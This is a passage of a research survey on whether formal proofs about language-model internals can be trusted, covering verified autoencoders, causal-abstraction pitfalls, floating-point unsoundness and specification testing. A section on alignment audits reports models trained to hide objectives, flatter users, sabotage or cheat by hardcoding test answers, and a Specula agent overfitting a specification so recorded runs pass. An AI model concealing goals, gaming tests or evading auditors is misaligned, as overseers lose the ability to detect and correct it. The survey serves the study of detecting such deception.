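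Ladner and Althoff propose to verify a whole model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP after it. The verifier would have to show that every output of one block falls inside the box for the next. Their current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of five in GPT-2's layer 6. Larger boxes make the certificates much weaker. In a separate test with boxes of equal width in every coordinate, they widened the boxes fivefold and retrained the autoencoder to match, and the typical certified δ rose from 95 to about 18,100.

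Attention is another difficulty because each token's result depends on all the earlier tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to carry a set of possible inputs through attention while keeping the sum of the attention weights at exactly 1. For a limited set of changes to an input, they use it to certify which tokens get the most attention, how much attention the relevant tokens receive in total, and how widely the attention spreads.

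*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* concludes that compact proofs and proved circuits still work only on small models. The largest language model in Ladner and Althoff's experiments has 2.6 billion parameters, and the proofs for it cover one layer at a time. No work described here proves a property of the internals of a complete language model. Gross and colleagues doubt that a short explanation always exists for why small errors do not build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior, an idea developed at the Alignment Research Center, which funded their work.

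## How can a proved property of internals still be wrong?

Even if someone overcame the problems of scale and proved a property of a whole language model's internals, the proof could mislead people for the same reasons that verified software has gone wrong. The property might concern the wrong thing or hold for an uninformative reason, or the proof might depend on a false assumption. Researchers have demonstrated many of these errors, mostly in small networks or single layers.

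### Labels that do not fit their features

A theorem about a feature is a statement about numbers. When Ladner and Althoff's verifier certifies that a feature stays among the 20 most active, the proof identifies the feature by its position in a list. The feature's label, perhaps "pathogen", comes from a separate catalogue, and changing it would not affect the proof's validity. People who rely on the proof also need the feature to track pathogens, and no step of the proof supports that.

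A dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models write the labels. One model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common, and another scores the description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of inaccurate labels. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one feature had a label about web development instructions. Texts written to match the label did not activate the feature, because it responds to code in one programming language, Dart. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. This label fits the texts that activate the feature but is far too broad.

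It is hard to say how often labels fail. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares automatic labels with descriptions from a model trained to describe features. It then examines disagreements that had been counted as the model's mistakes. The automatic label was poor in 43.5% of them, and the model had made an error in only 27%. These percentages cover only the disagreements, so they don't give an error rate for labels in general.

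*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an overall rate. Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours judging features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. According to the results, 45% to 51% of the layer's 16,384 features had explanations that fit. But each researcher reached a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier trained on their judgements filled in the rest.

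The classifier was not very good at judging whether a feature had a good explanation. One researcher prepared reference verdicts with help from a language model, and the team scored the other verdicts by how well they agreed with these, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The researchers' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Of the features that the researchers judged themselves, 47% to 58% had good explanations, but the software had picked many of those features because they were hard to classify. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of about half, for one dictionary for one layer.

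For 5% to 9% of the features, the explanation failed because it missed a real pattern, and a better explanation would fix that. For 43% to 46%, it failed because the feature activated on texts with no coherent pattern. No explanation would be right for such a feature, so rewording a property that mentions it would not help.

A label can also be right about every text that activates a feature and still be unsafe to rely on. Suppose a feature is labelled "harmful request". Reading the texts that activate it can show that they all contain harmful requests, but not that every harmful request activates it. A safety auditor who sees that the feature is off and concludes that a request is harmless needs the second claim to be true. One feature in the *DECODE* study responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature.

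Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such gaps are. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. The method uses no labels, so a bad label cannot affect the result. They tested 1,347 features that had scored well on a standard automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

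The new texts do not seem to be the problem. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. About 6% of these apparently good features therefore miss at least half of what they seem to represent. The share in the whole dictionary may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled for activating too rarely or not activating reliably on shortened texts. They also found that larger dictionaries miss more on average.

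Better specification would fix the label for the Dart feature, and testing both directions of the claim would expose the gap at "state". "Deception" is harder, because people would first have to agree whether it includes a bluff in poker, a lie told by a character in a story, or a false answer the model cannot check. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question" among the field's open problems.

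### Stability that means nothing

Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network can satisfy their measure of stability trivially. If its large constant terms keep the same harmless-looking features active on every input, the 20 most active features never change, so the overlap between any two inputs is 1 no matter what the model is doing. They therefore also require δ-equivalence, a close match with the model.

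That rules out their example but not a slightly more elaborate one. Given any sparse autoencoder that meets the requirement, one can add 20 features that ignore the input, always activate very strongly, and contribute nothing to the reconstruction. The autoencoder's output stays the same, and so does δ, but the new features fill the top 20 on every input. Nobody would do this in an honest attempt to understand a model, but a training method that rewarded certified stability could push an autoencoder toward it.

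A better specification can fix this. The hardware engineers' vacuity check would work here, with "these features are active on every input" as the stronger property. If the set of features is useful, running the autoencoder on a few thousand ordinary texts would be enough to refute that property.

Missing features are a harder case. If the dictionary has no feature for bioweapons, it is trivial to prove that no such feature ever becomes active. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that even a faithful replacement network may have too few features to represent something unsafe. They suggest that an error that stays large despite training is a sign of missing features. But the size of the error doesn't identify the missing concept, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

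### Maps that do the computing

In causal abstraction, the researcher chooses the interpretation map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
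- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The match comes from the map. Each input produces a distinct state, so the map can in effect identify the input from the state and compute the algorithm's variables from it. Every output also has a state that leads to it, so for any intervention the map can supply a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve which input it received and be able to produce every output.

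Their experiments are more worrying than the theorem. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The team trained maps to match this algorithm to Pythia models, a family of small language models, saved at several stages of training. When the map was an eight-layer neural network, it achieved a perfect score even on models with random weights, before any training. Those models cannot do the task, so the algorithm cannot explain how they do it, and they do not meet the theorem's last condition.

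Sutter and colleagues report one limit of their own result, which is that the maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests that it would be useful to require maps to work on new kinds of input. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have been enough, because the maps passed that test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that it does not make the idea of implementing an algorithm useless. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They would keep the loose definition, because even a contrived map lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a match explains a network's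 behaviour well only if it helps predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

They are also reassured that the contrived maps are hard to find, noting that reversible neural networks failed to learn them. That failure involved one algorithm in an experiment on a small network, and the original team attributed it to the map having too little capacity. The maps for the random language models were evidently easy enough to learn.

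A common precaution is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but not bend it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce a false match. One of their examples is the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, adds two-digit numbers using an internal variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

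A simplified version shows how a map can fake this. Suppose the model's state includes two unrelated numbers:

- c is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but the model makes no use of c.
- s is normally 0. If something pushes it above 1, the model's answer goes up by 10, and if something pushes it below −1, the answer goes down by 10.

A linear map can describe the same state with the numbers u = c and w = s − c. The researcher now copies u from one sum to the other and leaves w alone. Because s = w + u, the new value of s is

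s = 0 + (c in the source) − (c in the base)

For the two sums above, this is −1 − 1 = −2, so the answer drops to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. If both sums need a carry, s stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change, which also matches the prediction. The hypothesis passes every such test, although c has no effect on the answer when the model runs normally.

Sutter and colleagues found this arrangement in the real model. Their map did well on the intervention test, but when they deleted the two dimensions it relied on, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. A model that needed the carry variable at that point should have done much worse. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Using the same kind of map on another model, the team also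 found support for the nonsensical hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

Restricting the maps to rotations of the space made both results harder to fake, but the team also proved that rotations can still produce false matches under narrower conditions.

A better specification could exclude many false matches by fixing the type of map in advance, requiring success on new kinds of input, and requiring the model to get worse when someone removes the supposed variable. But researchers have no agreed rule for how complicated a map can be before it is doing the computing itself. The 2025 paper calls this a dilemma, since some networks seem to store information in ways that a linear map would miss. The problem is partly conceptual, because people still disagree about what it means for a network to represent something.

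### Many explanations that all fit

Even a match with no tricks in it may not be unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possibilities in a network small enough that they could try every circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

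A search of the network found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. A second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behave like the algorithms' variables. It found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations per network from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

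These totals exaggerate the variety, because two circuits that differ by a single neuron count as separate explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A large model that uses its capacity for many tasks might therefore have fewer for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not affect large language models, but they think anyone who believes this should have to show it.

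A proof that a circuit matches the network would be correct for any of the 85 circuits, so it would be a mistake to conclude from one such proof that the network computes XOR only in that way.

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the defence that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, the existence of others may not matter. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An explanation can also be useful without being exact. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple algorithm that gets a few cases wrong may explain a network better than a complicated one that reproduces all its mistakes. The accuracy bounds that Gross and colleagues proved for small transformers hold whether or not the explanation behind them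 is right.

This defence works as long as the competing explanations agree about the inputs that people care about. For inputs of 0 and 1, both of these formulas compute XOR:

a + b − 2ab and |a − b|

The formulas a + b − 2ab and |a − b| agree when a and b are each 0 or 1, but when both are 0.5, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. Someone who had checked them only on 0 and 1 would have no reason to prefer either, and at least one would give a wrong prediction. Having several explanations is therefore harmless for describing tested behaviour, but it matters much more for predicting untested behaviour, which is often why people look inside a network. A specification can deal with this by stating the inputs for which the explanation has to hold, without requiring it to be unique.

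### The wrong inputs

Somebody has to choose those inputs, and the choice can be wrong. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to make this choice automatically for image classifiers. A user writes a requirement in English, for example that the network should still recognise a bird if something covers its beak. A language model picks out the object ("beak") and the change ("cover"), and an object detector finds the beak in the photo. A verifier then tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every such change to those pixels.

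The language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of requests about birds, but the detector, with its best settings, found the object only 55% of the time. In the remaining cases, a successful proof could be about the bird's wing or a patch of sky. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the translation "maintains high fidelity to user intent".

Even the paper's simplest example, a requirement about loan applicants "younger than 50", contains a small error. The suggested formula is age ≤ 50, which includes people who are exactly 50. This makes the property slightly too strong, so it could raise a false alarm about a 50-year-old but could not give false assurance about anyone younger.

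Their procedure shows the user the selected region before verification begins, which is a good remedy for the detector's mistakes. A user can easily see whether a box on a photo contains a beak, but nobody can tell by looking at one of Ladner and Althoff's boxes of internal states whether it leaves out the states a model enters when it deceives someone. Even if verifiers could start from a set of sentences instead of a box, the set would be hard to define, because there is no agreed test for whether two sentences mean the same thing.

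### The wrong distance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied image classifiers with a proof that small changes to the pixels cannot alter the answer. They found changes within the certified limit that made human judges see a different handwritten digit. The classifier kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, but that answer was now wrong. The proof was valid, but it assumed that an image's correct label stays the same when no pixel changes by much. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that making classifiers more resistant to small changes can make this problem worse.

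Distances between internal states can mislead in a similar way. δ-equivalence limits the error in each coordinate separately, but a feature is often a direction that combines many coordinates. If a direction gives all 768 of GPT-2's coordinates equal weight, an error of 1 in every coordinate adds up to √768, or about 28, along that direction. A replacement network could therefore have a certified δ of 1 and still have a large error in one feature.

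Researchers could easily write a property that limits the error along chosen directions instead, but they would have to know which directions the model uses. They can show people a digit and ask what they see, but they have no comparable way to judge whether two internal states mean the same thing.

### The wrong arithmetic

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, for example, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. This has the following effect:

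| Calculation | Exact result | 32-bit result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 1 | 0 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

A verifier that does the subtraction first can prove that the result is exactly 1, but the deployed program gets 0 if it does the addition first.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked verifiers with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. The attack misled every verifier they tested. Because they designed the networks to do this, the results don't show how often an ordinary trained network would violate its proved property.

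This is an assumption error that a better specification could fix. The proof would have to cover the number format and every order of operations that the deployed system might use, which Szász and colleagues argue would take far more computation. But nobody would have to decide what the specification's terms mean, because the floating-point standard defines the result of every addition to the last bit.

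## Which ways of checking a specification carry over to claims about internals?

No program can decide whether a specification matches what a person meant (Lahiri, 2024, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*), but engineers can look for signs of a mismatch in several ways. Most of these have some equivalent for neural networks, though often a weaker one.

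### Planting faults in programs

Mutation testing means breaking a program on purpose to see whether its tests catch the fault. For a verified program, the specification takes the place of the tests. An engineer makes a small change to the code and reruns the verifier. If the changed program, or mutant, still passes, the specification may be too weak.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return every element two arrays have in common. Its specification required each element of the result to be in both arrays, but did not require the result to include every shared element. The verifier therefore accepts a version of the function without the lines that add elements, which always returns an empty list.

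Their tool makes such changes automatically in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They ran it on 794 programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. They had to inspect the mutants by hand because a mutant can also survive when the change doesn't affect what the program computes.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, replace that inspection with evidence a computer can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool searches for a mutant that passes verification and an input on which it gives a different answer from the original program. To show that one is strong, the tool uses the verifier to prove that any two outputs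 allowed for the same input are equal.

One function in the dataset computes the minimum number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its specification requires only that the answer be at least 0, so a mutant that always returns 0 also passes. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. The benchmarks had already labelled most of these as weak, so the result is not an estimate for real projects. But 16.3% of the labels were wrong. Among single-function files in the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

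A strong specification can still be wrong. The mistaken rounding formula in libcrux gives exactly one output for each input, so it would count as strong if someone wrote code to match it. A specification can also be weak on purpose, like the one that lets seL4's scheduler pick any ready thread.

Engineers can test a specification by mutating it instead of the code. If they make it stricter and the program still satisfies it, the original specification required less than the program does. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) uses this and other techniques, which together exposed ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

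Finding a mutant that exposes a specification error can take many attempts in a large system. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of IronFleet's code, to test whether it would rediscover a gap in the specification that allowed the system to execute a repeated request twice. It found the gap in all three functions they tried, after averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts. IronFleet describes its protocol and implementation separately, so a mutant could pass verification only if it changed both in matching ways.

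### Planting circuits and hidden behaviours

To run the same kind of test on a method for explaining networks, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of them. Many of their algorithms come from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Gupta and colleagues train a more realistic network to follow the same algorithm, so that swapping its activations has the effect expected from the algorithm. They also train the components outside the circuit, the part that carries out the algorithm, to have no effect on the output. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method finds with the known one.

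That last step makes the test fair, but it also makes the network unusual. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network trained in the ordinary way. A method that finds the intended circuit in the test network may do worse in a network where many circuits fit.

Other researchers train a model to show a chosen behaviour but let training determine the internals that produce it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model that had learned to conceal its objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

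People know the answer after playing such a game once, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version for AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, by training models on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

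| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to a model's internals helped only sometimes. On the easiest group of models, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

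In one case, the investigator used sparse autoencoders and discovered in 8 of 16 runs that a model was biased against AI regulation. It discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with a tool that put words at the start of the model's answers. A feature can also be informative without leading an investigator to the right hypothesis. In another case, the model cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

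Results also depend on how actively the model conceals its behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an agent examine five models together, and they identified all three saboteurs without flagging either of the two harmless models. The harmless models mattered because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every saboteur. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

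A planted behaviour can also fail to take hold, just as a mutant can compute the same thing as the original. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only AuditBench models that had clearly picked up their behaviour, seven in all. The audit trains a small random share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it sooner than one that doesn't.

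The method was also tried on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes pretends to have run code. When only 5% of the adjustable parameters were trained, it did this 64% as strongly as when all of them were. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had failed to elicit, the figure was 0%. The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it.

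Natural examples like this are valuable because planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges over the whole of training could be more spread out. Programmers can choose mutations that resemble mistakes they have seen, but nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to copy when planting behaviours.

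### Rechecking Amazon's proofs

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year rechecking a C library that Amazon Web Services had already verified. The library had 169 proofs, each covering one function. The team moved all of them to a second verifier, SeaHorn, and most of them to two further tools. They reported no new bugs in the library, although they list one function that breaks a rule of C with unknown consequences. The specifications had six errors:

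| Error | How the team found it |
| --- | --- |
| A buffer with capacity above zero could count as valid without having any memory | A vacuity check, then allowing requests for memory to fail |
| An empty string and an empty buffer counted as different | Allowing requests for memory to fail |
| A test for overflow in multiplication was really a test for overflow in addition | Removing a limit on the inputs |
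| A check in a priority queue came after a condition that could never be true | A vacuity check |
| A precondition used the rule for the wrong kind of string | A compiler warning |
| A simplified stand-in for a deletion function did not lower the count of entries | Using the real function |

The overflow error shows how a convenient assumption can hide a mistake. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁶³ × 2 is too large to store but 2⁶³ + 2 is not, so the test gives the wrong result. Checking the full range of one input took too long, so the original proof limited it to 0 or the largest possible number, and the wrong test happens to work for both values.

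Amazon's correction may have created a new problem. The test now uses the verifier's overflow check, but the function calls the same check when the library is compiled for that verifier. The proof therefore compares that check with itself and does not verify the code that customers run.

Amazon's engineers had relied on line coverage, which reports the lines a proof reaches. The report for the priority queue showed that the proof never reached the check, but apparently nobody acted on it, and the error remained for at least two years. Some lines go unreached for good reasons, so there is no obvious level of coverage that a proof should reach. SeaHorn's vacuity check gives a specific warning about each unreachable check.

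Researchers could run most of these checks on neural networks today. They can count how often a feature is active and how often a claim's precondition occurs. They can also repeat a test with longer texts or in other languages to see whether a claim depends on limits chosen for convenience.

The case of the deletion function has an especially close parallel in transcoders, which are simplified stand-ins for MLP layers. A proof about a model that contains a transcoder might not hold for the original model. Priya and colleagues put the real deletion function back and ran the proof again. Researchers can put the real MLP layer back and run the model on sample texts, but they cannot yet produce a proof about the complete model. They could instead prove a bound on the difference between the stand-in and the layer, as Ladner and Althoff did for small sets of internal states.

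### Testing the boundary

Fonseca and colleagues used the lessons of their study to build a toolkit called PK, which tests the code around the verified parts. Three small programs connect directly to Verdi's shim layer, with the verified code removed. Each tests a condition the verified code relies on, such as messages between servers arriving intact. Another tool sits between the server and the operating system and duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes partway, and returns false errors. The toolkit also gives the verifier tasks that should fail, to confirm that it reports failure.

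PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the test in Chapar that could never fail, the verifier that reported success after an interruption, and the function in Verdi that ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues designed PK after finding these bugs, so 13 out of 16 is not an estimate of how well it would find new ones.

This approach carries over to networks almost unchanged, because the code around a network is ordinary software. If a company uses a feature to raise an alarm, engineers can send in an activation vector that should trigger the alarm and check that someone receives it. They can process the same text alone and alongside other requests, in case the order of arithmetic changes the result. They can also give the verifier a false claim and check that it doesn't prove it.

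Researchers could even test whether a proof applies while the model runs, much as Intel turned its assumptions into checkers. If a theorem covers a box of internal states, a program can check whether each new state is inside it. It is harder to decide what to do when a state is outside. Ladner and Althoff drew their boxes around paraphrases of a single sentence, so most ordinary text would probably produce states outside them.

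### Comparing a specification with real runs

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs cloud services that need a tamper-proof record. Its servers agree on that record using a modified version of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how CCF's developers checked the modified protocol without proving CCF's 63,000 lines of C++ correct.

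They wrote a specification in TLA⁺, a language for describing a system's states and the steps between them. They then added 15 statements to the code that record events such as sending a message. Trace validation compares such a record with the specification. If T is the set of behaviours that fit the record and S is the set the specification allows, the test is

T ∩ S ≠ ∅

At least one behaviour that the specification allows must fit the record of what happened. Many behaviours can fit, because the record leaves out things such as lost messages. The developers changed their tool to stop at the first match, which cut one check from about an hour to less than a second. Connecting the main specification to the code took about two months of an engineer's time, and connecting a second, simpler one took about a week.

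The work exposed six serious bugs before they affected any users. In one case, the specification kept the leader's record of a server's progress unchanged when that server rejected a message, but the code could lower it. The developers changed one line of the specification to match the code. An automatic search of the revised specification then found a sequence of 34 states that violated one of the protocol's main safety properties, and a test confirmed the problem in the real system.

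Trace validation had found the disagreement, but the safety property showed that the code was at fault. Existing tests had triggered another of the six bugs without detecting it, because their assertions were too weak.

Recording a network's activations is even easier than adding statements to CCF, and researchers already compare those records with proposed algorithms. Interchange interventions also create states that ordinary runs might not produce. But researchers usually don't have anything like the safety property. Redwood Research, for example, had none when it revised its hypothesis about induction. The closest substitute is to make predictions about inputs or interventions that nobody used when revising the hypothesis.

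Trace validation also cannot reveal that a specification allows too much. One that allowed every behaviour would match every record.

### Second specifications and human readers

Arm and Intel found errors by comparing independent descriptions of a processor, which is a good reason to write a specification twice. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend that tests of a specification come from people who did not write it. For a network, two teams could describe the same component separately and look for inputs on which their descriptions disagree. But both teams would probably start from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they could make the same mistake about other texts. Arm's engineers could also settle disagreements by asking the architects what they had intended.

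The most common way to check a specification is to read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. They showed 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a formal description of the plans the blue team might follow. Participants had to decide whether every plan that fitted the description would win, some would lose, or no plan could fit it.

The average score was 45%. Half of the descriptions were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually approved both the valid descriptions and those that allowed the blue team to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident.

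Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods, and none had the weeks that an engineering team might spend on a specification. Their bias towards approval is still a concern, because a reviewer's main job is to find bad specifications. A simple precaution would be to mix in specifications with known errors and record how many each reviewer catches.

Claims about internals can be harder to read than formulas about a game. Bugrara (2019) argues in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* that the value of verification depends on the specification being easier to understand than the program. A box around GPT-2's internal states takes 1,536 numbers to write down, a minimum and a maximum for each of 768 coordinates.

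### Specifications written by AI

AI systems now write many specifications, so some of these checks have to catch mistakes made by AI. One source of mistakes is translating ordinary language into a formal statement. In about 13% of the OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In software, the ladder function's specification required the result only to be "at least 0" instead of "the minimum number of rungs", and the proof succeeded because so little remained to prove.

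People make such mistakes too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that automatic testing found gaps in around 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely used benchmarks. The method, which tries a specification on many generated examples, was developed to check specifications written by AI.

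In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote TLA⁺ specifications for 48 existing systems, including the database MongoDB. The agents read each system's code, documentation and history, added recording statements to the code and ran trace validation. If a record did not fit the specification, they repaired the specification. They then searched it for violations of the properties they had inferred and tried to reproduce each violation in the real system. The agents found 249 bugs this way. The team reported 89 of them, and developers have confirmed 68.

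The agents sometimes overfitted a specification to the recorded runs when repairing it. In Kudu, a storage system, a server should delete entries from the end of its log only if they conflict with the leader's. An agent changed the specification so that the server always overwrote them. Every recorded run then passed, but a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught this because it also checks each repaired specification against the rule that no two servers may commit different entries at the same position.

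An agent can also decide that the rule is wrong. Raft requires committed entries to be on permanent storage, but the agents found in MongoDB's history that its developers had deliberately relaxed this requirement for speed, so the agents wrote a weaker property. Cheng and colleagues require evidence for such changes, because an agent that takes its specification from the code could otherwise turn the code's mistakes into requirements.

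AI-written hypotheses about networks carry the same risk. An agent rewarded for matching recorded activations can produce a complicated map that fits them but explains nothing, like the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on random networks. Specula's remedy depends on a rule like Raft's, which people had settled on long before the agent saw the code, and there is no comparable rule for how a language model must represent deception.

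The system that turns English requirements into queries for network verifiers has a related limitation. Elboher and colleagues tried it on a table of loan applicants and on photos of birds. For the loans, the language models identified the right feature in 98% of requests, and finding it in the data was trivial because each feature had its own column. Objects in the photos were much harder to find. In 83% of cases, at least one of the settings the team tried located the right object, but someone still had to recognise which setting had succeeded. A language model's activations are more like the photos than the table because they have no labelled columns.

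### A checklist for a claim about deception

Suppose a company wants to rely on the claim "this feature is active whenever the model plans to deceive". Written out, it becomes

for every input x in D, if P(x) then a(x) > θ

Here D is the domain, P(x) means that the model plans to deceive when given x, a(x) is the feature's highest activation on x, and θ is the threshold for counting the feature as active.

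P is the hardest part to write. If P means that certain other features are active, the claim is only about features, and someone still has to connect them with deception. If P means that the model tells the user something it has elsewhere shown to be false, the claim leaves out plans to deceive that the model has not yet carried out. If researchers identify those plans by looking at the feature itself, the claim is true by definition.

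| Check | What it would require | Possible now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuity | Inputs in D on which the model does plan to deceive | For planted or prompted deception. For natural deception, only if someone finds examples |
| Mutation | A copy of the model trained to deceive with the feature off. The claim should fail for this copy | As an experiment, though the copy may not resemble a naturally deceptive model |
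| Loosened assumptions | The same test with longer texts, other languages and the model's own layers in place of any replacement network | As a test, but not as a proof about the whole model |
| Boundary | Known activations sent through the deployed alarm system, in the number format it uses | Yes |
| Comparison with real runs | A record of the feature during ordinary use, and a separate judgement of when the model was planning to deceive | The record, yes. No reliable source exists for the judgement |
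| Second specification | Another team's definition of P, based on different evidence | For example conversations, but not for internal states |
| Human review | Reviewers who judge the claim alongside others with known errors | Yes, if people can read the claim |

The mutation check tests the company's procedure as well as the feature. If the altered copy deceives people with the feature off and the claim still passes, P does not detect that kind of deception. If the claim fails, as it should, the procedure works in this case. The company would also have learned that further training can separate the feature from deception, so it would need to repeat its checks after every update.

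Even good results from planted models would leave a lot of room for error. Suppose researchers made 14 deceptive models independently, and the feature was active in all of them. They could be 95% confident only that the feature would miss no more than about 19% of models made in the same way, because 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. To bring that figure below 1%, they would need about 300 models without a miss, and the result would still cover only the kinds of deception they had thought to plant.

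## What could a proved property of internals add to an alignment claim?

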